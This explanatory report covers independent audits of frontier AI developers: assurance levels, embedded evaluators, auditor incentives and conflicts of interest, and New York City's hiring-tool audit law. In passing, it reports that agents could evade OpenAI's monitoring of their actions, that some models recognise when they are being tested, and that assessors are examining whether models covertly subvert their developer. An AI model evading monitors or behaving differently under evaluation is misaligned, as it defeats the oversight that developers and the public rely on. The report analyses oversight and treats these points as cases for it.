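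Interviews help an auditor decide where to look. An engineer might mention a plan to loosen the filter next month, which no test of the current version would reveal. Staff are less reliable when they estimate quantities. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and individual speed is different from the speed of the whole company.

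### Corrections, conclusion and expiry

The company then reads a draft and can point out factual errors, such as the auditor having counted every automatic retry as a new request. It should not press the auditor to soften its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence.

Companies also want time to fix weaknesses before assessors publish them, and OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay can protect users, since others could exploit a published weakness, but it also means that the report describes a system the company has since changed. In summer 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI later told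 them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had not verified the fixes.

A careful conclusion about the assistant might read: "Between 1 and 14 March, version 4.2, with filter version 7, answered fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of the kinds we tested, in English and Spanish, in the developer's app. This finding lapses if the developer replaces the model, changes the filter or adds a tool." This is a much narrower claim than "independent audit finds assistant safe". Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically once a key assumption fails, so nobody has to remember to withdraw them.

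### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risk across the company. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, and at level 4 it can rule out significant deception by the company.

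For the assistant, a level 1 auditor might test the version the developer supplied and accept the developer's description of the filter. A level 2 auditor might also read the logs and find out who can change the filter and why. A level 3 auditor would check more of this independently, including systems the developer uses only internally. A level 4 auditor would have to rule out that the developer had prepared a stricter version for the audit or deleted embarrassing records.

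In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and called for research and early pilots. Some assessors have since had access to much more non-public information, as level 2 requires, but they have used it to answer narrow questions rather than to examine a whole company.

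### How a sound test can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or company from only one part of it. The test of that part may be sound, but people conclude too much from it.

Sometimes the risk lies in a model other than the one in use. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came from internal models that the company had not released. According to Infobae, Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included data from unreleased models. Even a pre-launch test may examine a different version from the one that customers get. In a November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI said that since GPT-4 it had supported outside evaluations of "early model checkpoints", versions saved partway through development.

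Settings can also change after the audit, which is known as configuration drift. If the engineer loosens the filter and the assistant goes from answering 0.8 in 1,000 dangerous requests to 3 in 1,000, the daily number of dangerous answers rises from 80 to 300. Sometimes the tested settings differ from the public ones from the start. OpenAI (2026) says that some outside cybersecurity tests deliberately use lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do, so their results don't show how the public version ordinarily behaves.

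Parts that seem safe alone can be dangerous together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes flaws in an AI agent that US government testers first thought harmless and later found to be serious in combination. The same can happen with several agents. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the field lacked good approaches for understanding what groups of agents are doing. If he is right, auditors who test each agent separately would get little assurance about a company that runs hundreds of them together, and they do not yet have a good alternative.

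### Keeping a conclusion up to date

Brundage and colleagues recommend examining different aspects of a company at different intervals. Periodic deep assessments would cover things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and automated monitoring would track things that change quickly, such as a system's settings.

A review after each important change is the cheapest of these to arrange, but the company usually knows about the change first, so the auditor depends on it to report the change and to agree that it is important. Ten adjustments to a filter might each be too small to trigger a review but together double the number of dangerous answers. Voluntary promises give companies even more discretion. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says only that it "may" repeat adversarial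 testing periodically or after changes to its code or infrastructure.

Continuous monitoring relies less on the company's judgement. If the auditor sent the assistant 1,000 test requests a day, it would expect about 6 dangerous answers a week before the engineer loosened the filter and 21 a week afterwards. The auditor would probably notice within a week or two, whereas a yearly audit might not find the problem for months. But the developer might recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently, and some models can tell that they are being tested. Monitoring real use avoids both problems, though the monitor may miss some activity. METR and Redwood found a method that agents at OpenAI could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

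An auditor also needs to know that the model it tested is the one in service. It can record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameters that changes if any of them does. Later it can compare this with the hash of the model on the company's servers, if it can independently verify which model the servers are running. The hash covers only the model and would not change if the company loosened the filter, so the auditor also needs to check the filter, instructions and tools.

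Charnock and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs and secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer) as ways to give outsiders deeper access without exposing a company's secrets. These techniques could eventually make such checks easier, but according to the paper, they probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI also considers a combination of methods more convincing than any one method. In the company's view, fixed tests are good for comparing one model with the next but cover only known risks. AI agents that search for misbehaviour can find new problems, but their results don't show how often those problems occur in real use. Observing the system in use helps with that.

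### From days to months

Until recently, outside evaluators typically had only days to test a model. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that fail and run them again. With only a few days, they may have to rely on existing tests, and a model may pass because those tests were wrong for it.

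The 2026 engagements were longer, though not always by much. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and eventually had six. One researcher each from METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The public summary, published on 22 October, described the system as it had been three months earlier.

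From 12 August to 29 October, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff. METR estimated that the pace had doubled for well-defined tasks compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

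In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR's assessment began well before that pledge and was separate from it, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He still called the assessment a good illustration of why embedded evaluators are useful.

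### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge in September and promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
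|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful outputs | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
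| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assignment is the most ambitious. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to do so during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The claim about internal use matters most for the problem of the untested model, because examining a public product could not settle it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can consult training code,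 datasets and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

Transluce will see the raw chains of thought of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI granted or declined. But it can't publish results about internal-only models, under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A follow-up planned for early 2027 would examine how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether to release a model.

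Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to an audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this kind of work "supplementation", in which outsiders focus more on adding expertise or capacity to a developer's own assessments than on checking its claims. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as independent confirmation that they are safe.

The pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else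 approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee worried about safety might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has also agreed to let outsiders examine training and internal use, which pre-release tests of a finished product rarely cover. But as thezvi notes, none of the four pilots includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Under the Illinois Act, such checks will be a central part of an auditor's job from 2028.

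## Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI chose the four organisations in its pilots, agreed terms with each, and can decide whether to invite them back. An assessor who hopes for another invitation has a reason to judge OpenAI leniently, even if nobody at the company hints at it.

### The supervisor in the middle

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of how supervisors come to side with the people they supervise. A principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent, and the supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent's work, which the supervisor can hide but cannot forge. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent can offer the supervisor part of that money to report finding nothing. Both then do better than if the supervisor had reported honestly. The principal cannot tell a supervisor who took the offer from one who looked hard and found nothing.

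The principal can outbid the agent by paying the supervisor at least as much for damaging evidence as the agent would pay to hide it. If a damaging report would delay a new AI model and cost its developer $50 million, a regulator would have to offer the auditor about $50 million for the report to be sure of outbidding the developer. The principal can also reduce what the agent stands to lose, so that the agent is willing to pay less to hide the evidence. A smaller penalty for failing an audit would make collusion less likely, but it would also give the developer less reason to build a safe system.

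In Tirole's model, the agent has to arrange the side payment in secret. An AI developer usually doesn't need to, because it hires the auditor itself and pays a legal fee. The prospect of next year's fee can influence the auditor as a bribe would, even if no one makes an offer.

### When an honest report pays

Suppose an auditor cares only about money and has found a serious weakness in a client's system. If it reports the weakness, it loses future business worth B. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability p that someone will find out, and it will then lose L through fines, lawsuits and departing clients. An honest adverse report pays only if

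p × L > B

With $6 million of future business at risk, the loss on detection has to be above $30 million if the chance of detection is 20%, and above $120 million if it is 5%.

A small auditor may not have much to lose. If it has three clients, each worth $6 million, a scandal that closed the firm would cost it $18 million. At a 20% chance of detection, keeping quiet costs an expected $3.6 million and saves $6 million. An auditor with six such clients would expect to lose $7.2 million by keeping quiet, which is more than it would save. Auditors of frontier AI cannot easily find more clients, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

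An auditor's size does not fully protect its independence either. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The firm had far more to lose than Enron was worth to it, but the partners who handled Enron may have weighed that risk differently because so much of their work depended on that one client.

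Most people who evaluate AI probably took the job because they worry about its risks, and many would report a serious weakness whatever the consequences for them. Their honesty helps less if the company chooses the auditor, because the company can look for one with fewer scruples.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different incentives make auditors more honest comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The factories in the study hired and paid private audit firms, which visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

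Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

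The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

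Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of plants under the old system to find out how honest the ordinary audits were. The auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, and most of their readings fell just below it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

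Under the new system, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. However, auditors under the new system still placed suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. The regulator had real power over plants and had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten in the year before the study.

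Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, repeat visits or pay for accuracy would achieve alone. They found some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year. They also give reasons to think each change depends on the others. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Repeat visits would do little if plants chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

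Copying only the cheapest part could therefore produce disappointing results. The Illinois Act leaves the developer to choose and pay the auditor, and it has no equivalent of the repeat visits.

In an AI version of those visits, a second team would rerun a random sample of the auditor's tests. The team would need access to the exact version of the system the auditor tested, because otherwise the developer could blame any disagreement on an update. Even then, the team could check a refusal rate far more easily than an auditor's judgement that a company has a weak safety culture.

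### Bond ratings and aircraft certificates

Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay their debts. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that judged the same complex securities, built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which is consistent with the condition above. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but they suggest that the source of an auditor's fees can matter even without outright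 fraud.

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. Agencies then had less reason to please a client to collect the current fee, but they still wanted the client's next deal. If investors pay instead, each would like someone else to buy the rating, because it is easy to copy.

Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a company pays the people who check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the design on its behalf. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

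A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of safety concerns and had not passed them on. It also criticised the agency for delegating too much. Congress then passed a law giving the FAA more control over which employees act for it and making it illegal for managers to interfere with those employees' work.

Delegation had some justification, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA did and air travel had become very safe under similar arrangements. But a Boeing employee who reported a problem to the FAA risked delaying a product that her managers were in a hurry to sell. An evaluator embedded at an AI company is in a better position because another organisation pays her salary, though less so if that organisation depends on the AI company.

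### What AI assessors stand to lose

AI evaluators depend on developers for access to models as well as for money. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator that loses access to the newest models can't do its job, even if it is well funded.

METR has gone further than most auditors to avoid taking developers' money. According to its website, it does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack.

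METR can afford this because donors support it. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for donations and suggested that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR takes no fees, so it has none to lose under the condition above, but its access is still at risk. Donations can also create conflicts of interest, for instance if a large donor owns shares in an AI company.

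OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that payment never depends on the results. Like the Illinois Act, this policy rules out the crudest form of pressure, but it doesn't settle who gets the next contract.

Anthropic has hired staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as embedded evaluators. It said on its blog that it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The fee is presumably small for a company of Accenture's size, but any other business a consultancy does with its client could matter more than the audit, as with Andersen and Enron.

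Personal finances can create conflicts too. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company to become assessors may still hold shares they cannot yet sell, so a report that hurt the company could also cost them money. Other assessors may hope for a job there. A firm's owners can have a similar conflict if a client might buy the firm. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four assessors, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is a good sign of its independence, though few auditors will ever have a client that could offer their owners so much money.

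### Approval before publication

In Tirole's model, the supervisor decides whether to report evidence. Many AI developers can also remove evidence after the supervisor decides to report it.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. The contracts required testers to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval, which OpenAI describes as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Testers' results from unreleased models and the contract terms both counted as OpenAI's confidential information, so a tester who could not publish something might have been unable to explain why.

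METR went through this review in 2025, after assessing OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b. It reported that its conclusions did not change and that it made one material edit. METR had asked OpenAI to provide clear criteria for deciding when a model is dangerous, and its draft compared the final version of OpenAI's paper with an earlier one to show how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI considered the earlier version confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR disclosed the edit, but the comparison would have helped readers judge whether outside advice had made a difference.

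METR obtained better terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company then had to approve any non-public evidence METR disclosed. According to METR (2026), the companies had no editorial control over the public report.

OpenAI's pilots also improve on its 2025 contracts because the assessors can describe the conditions they work under. Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version and can hear disputes about redactions and access.

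Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. One limit is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from interviewing employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can say that it refused.

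Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its embedded staff, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but the power to approve staff would also let a company reject an assessor with a reputation for being difficult. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what assessors investigate.

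A public note about redactions is much better than silence. If Transluce wrote that it had to remove the evidence for its main conclusion, readers would know to be careful, though they still could not tell whether that evidence contained trade secrets or was embarrassing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 gave those employees a reason to hesitate.

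OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

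The researchers rejected OpenAI's reasons as a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him orally, without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang warned remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

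OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter about their dismissal. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

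Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has not released the evidence from its investigation, and the researchers' account rests largely on their memory of private conversations. Both sides could be partly right, since someone might break a rule on confidential information while trying to help an investigation that the company had invited. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

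The effect on other employees does not depend on who was right. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. An employee who does not know exactly what she may tell an assessor is safer saying too little, because she could be fired for saying too much. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell assessors and letting someone outside the company review any dismissal that involves contact with an assessor.

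### Pooling the money and assigning the auditor

Siegel-Singh, who compared AI audits with bond ratings, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators so that no developer pays its own evaluator. The six companies that signed the White House accord could match METR's $71 million with just under $12 million each, a modest cost for the largest companies. The same contribution would be more than 2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in Illinois, so a levy proportional to revenue would be fairer.

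A pool does not help much if each company still chooses its auditor, because a strict auditor could still lose clients and their fees. A pool run jointly by the companies could make things worse, since they could agree to stop funding a strict auditor. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act's provisions on licensed verification organisations. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

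Having an outside body assign auditors, which the California panel wants the state to consider, deals with this more directly, but few people can audit AI systems. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and they were measuring well-understood pollutants. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluation field was "not robust enough right now".

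Suppose that five teams in the world can properly test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and two of them include people who recently worked for the developer. With those two excluded, a lottery would have only three teams to choose from. Opening the lottery to all registered auditors would be worse, because it might pick a team that can't do the test. It would be more sensible to draw only from teams with the right skills, and to start with the kinds of test that several teams can already do.

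Compulsory rotation would strain a small field even more. If an auditor needs two months to learn how a company's systems work and each yearly audit lasts six months, each year's new auditor would spend a third of the audit learning. The evidence for rotation is also weak. Gujarat already limited firms to three years at the same plant, and their reports were still corrupt, probably because the next plant also wanted a lenient auditor. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors, but the 2002 reform law did not include it. Rotation may help stop auditors from becoming too friendly with a company's staff, but it should come after assignment.

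### Disclosure and insurers

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and needs no new institution. In September 2026, over 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. Having several groups could make a lenient report riskier for an auditor, because another group might find what the auditor left out. If two other groups each had an independent 20% chance of exposing an omission, there would be a 36% chance that at least one did so. The loss needed to keep the auditor in the earlier example honest would then fall from $30 million to about $17 million.

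Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, however. A reader who learns that the developer paid for an audit may not know whether to discount the result slightly or ignore it altogether. If every available auditor has a similar conflict, the reader has no better report to turn to.

Having insurers pay auditors might work better, because insurers lose money if an auditor misses a danger. Koivula and Tlaie cite an encouraging example from Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery there in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now certify products ranging from cars to medical devices.

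Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which inspections worked. AI catastrophes are rarer, and according to an argument published in Fortune (2026), insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging such risks. Insurers would therefore need good auditors before they could do much to improve auditing. A policy limit also caps an insurer's losses. If a policy covers up to $500 million and a disaster causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to pay for tests that would prevent the rest. Having insurers pay for audits looks more useful for frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, than for the disasters that worry legislators most.

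### When the government is the interested party

Most of these reforms move power from the company to the state and assume that the state wants to know the truth. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that it does not always. They worry that officials in a US administration could press a developer to build a secret loyalty to those officials into a model that the government uses. The agencies best placed to detect this all belong to the executive branch, so the officials might control the only auditors who could expose them.

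Developers would have reasons to cooperate with the executive branch, which decides on export licences for chips, can bring antitrust cases, and signed defence agreements with four AI companies in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. Dillingham and colleagues add that officials might never need to ask, since a company that wanted a contract could guess what would please them. The same problem arises when an auditor softens a report before anyone complains.

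They propose that Congress set up its own technical team to test the models the government uses. The team would report its results to Congress and, where possible, to the public. This would give the executive less control over the results, but a team under Congress would also face political pressure and would compete for the same scarce specialists. They concede that Congress moves slowly, and want independent researchers to start auditing the publicly available models in the meantime.

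The objection is serious, but it applies mainly to schemes that give one office control over the money, the choice of auditor and the report. A law could set the levy by a fixed formula, so that ministers could not cut the budget of an auditor who annoyed them. A public lottery among qualified teams would make it harder to pick a friendly auditor. Auditors with a right to publish could report bad news without an official's permission. In Gujarat, the research team raised the money and assigned the auditors itself, so the experiment did not test whether a government agency would have done both jobs as fairly.

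## What happens after an audit report

Suppose the auditor finds that the hypothetical assistant answers 30 in 1,000 dangerous requests in business customers' products, where it runs without the filter. This finding makes people safer only if someone acts on it.

The quickest response is to fix the weakness before the report is published. The developer's engineers could switch on the filter for those customers, and the auditor could rerun the tests and report the results from before and after the change. If the engineers do nothing, the auditor can only list the weakness as unresolved. Readers have only the company's word that a change worked if nobody retests it. Some commercial schemes include the retest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one that combines an accountants' examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

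A repair that would reduce sales may need a decision by the board, which can delay a release or order the repair. Under the White House accord, the committee of independent directors makes this decision. If the committee ignores a finding, people outside the company may never hear of it.

Customers can respond to a published audit report by leaving, and journalists by asking questions, but only if they can find and understand it. If nobody reads the report, the company has still met its duty to publish but has no new reason to change.

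A regulator with the right powers can order a company to fix the problems an auditor reports, and fine it if it refuses. The regulator needs staff who understand the report and are willing to defend the order in court. If the regulator does nothing about a bad report, the company learns that it can ignore the next one.

Insurers can refuse cover and customers can cancel contracts, but both act to protect themselves. A customer might accept a discount even though the system still endangers other people.

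Liability usually comes last, because someone has to suffer harm and then sue. People who never learn that an AI system contributed to their harm are unlikely to sue.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 relies mainly on disclosure. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants for a job or promotion if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

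New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

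New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), confirms that employers do not have to take any specific action on the results, although other laws still forbid discrimination. An employer therefore complies with Local Law 144 even if the results it publishes are very poor, but it breaks the law if it uses a tool without an audit, even a fair one.

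The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could cost about $547,000. Failing to notify candidates can add to the total.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

New York City began enforcing the law in July 2023. That autumn, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found audit reports posted by 18 of 391 employers (5%), notices to candidates posted by 13 (3%), and both posted by only 11. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

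The sample was not typical of the city's employers. The researchers drew it from companies that hire Cornell graduates, large internship providers, and companies whose audits they already knew about. Including that last group may have made compliance look more common than it was.

Even so, the study does not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool at all, or may give the tool's score less weight than an interview, and in either case it would not need an audit. Others may have posted a report where the students did not find it, or sent notices to candidates by email. Some employers probably did break the law, because they had never heard of it or had commissioned an audit and kept the results private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues could not work out how many employers should have complied.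 They call this problem "null compliance".

Of the 26 employers that replied to the team, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law changed that company's behaviour, but whether candidates benefited depends on how fairly its human recruiters treated them.

There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that mark. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, although it may simply have stopped using the tool.

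A later search found more audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They knew of no public collection run by the city. Some employers and auditors had replaced each old report with the new one, which made it hard to see whether a tool was becoming fairer. A city register would be a cheap improvement, especially if employers that used no tool covered by the law had to declare that there, because a missing entry would then suggest noncompliance.

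### Enforcement in New York City

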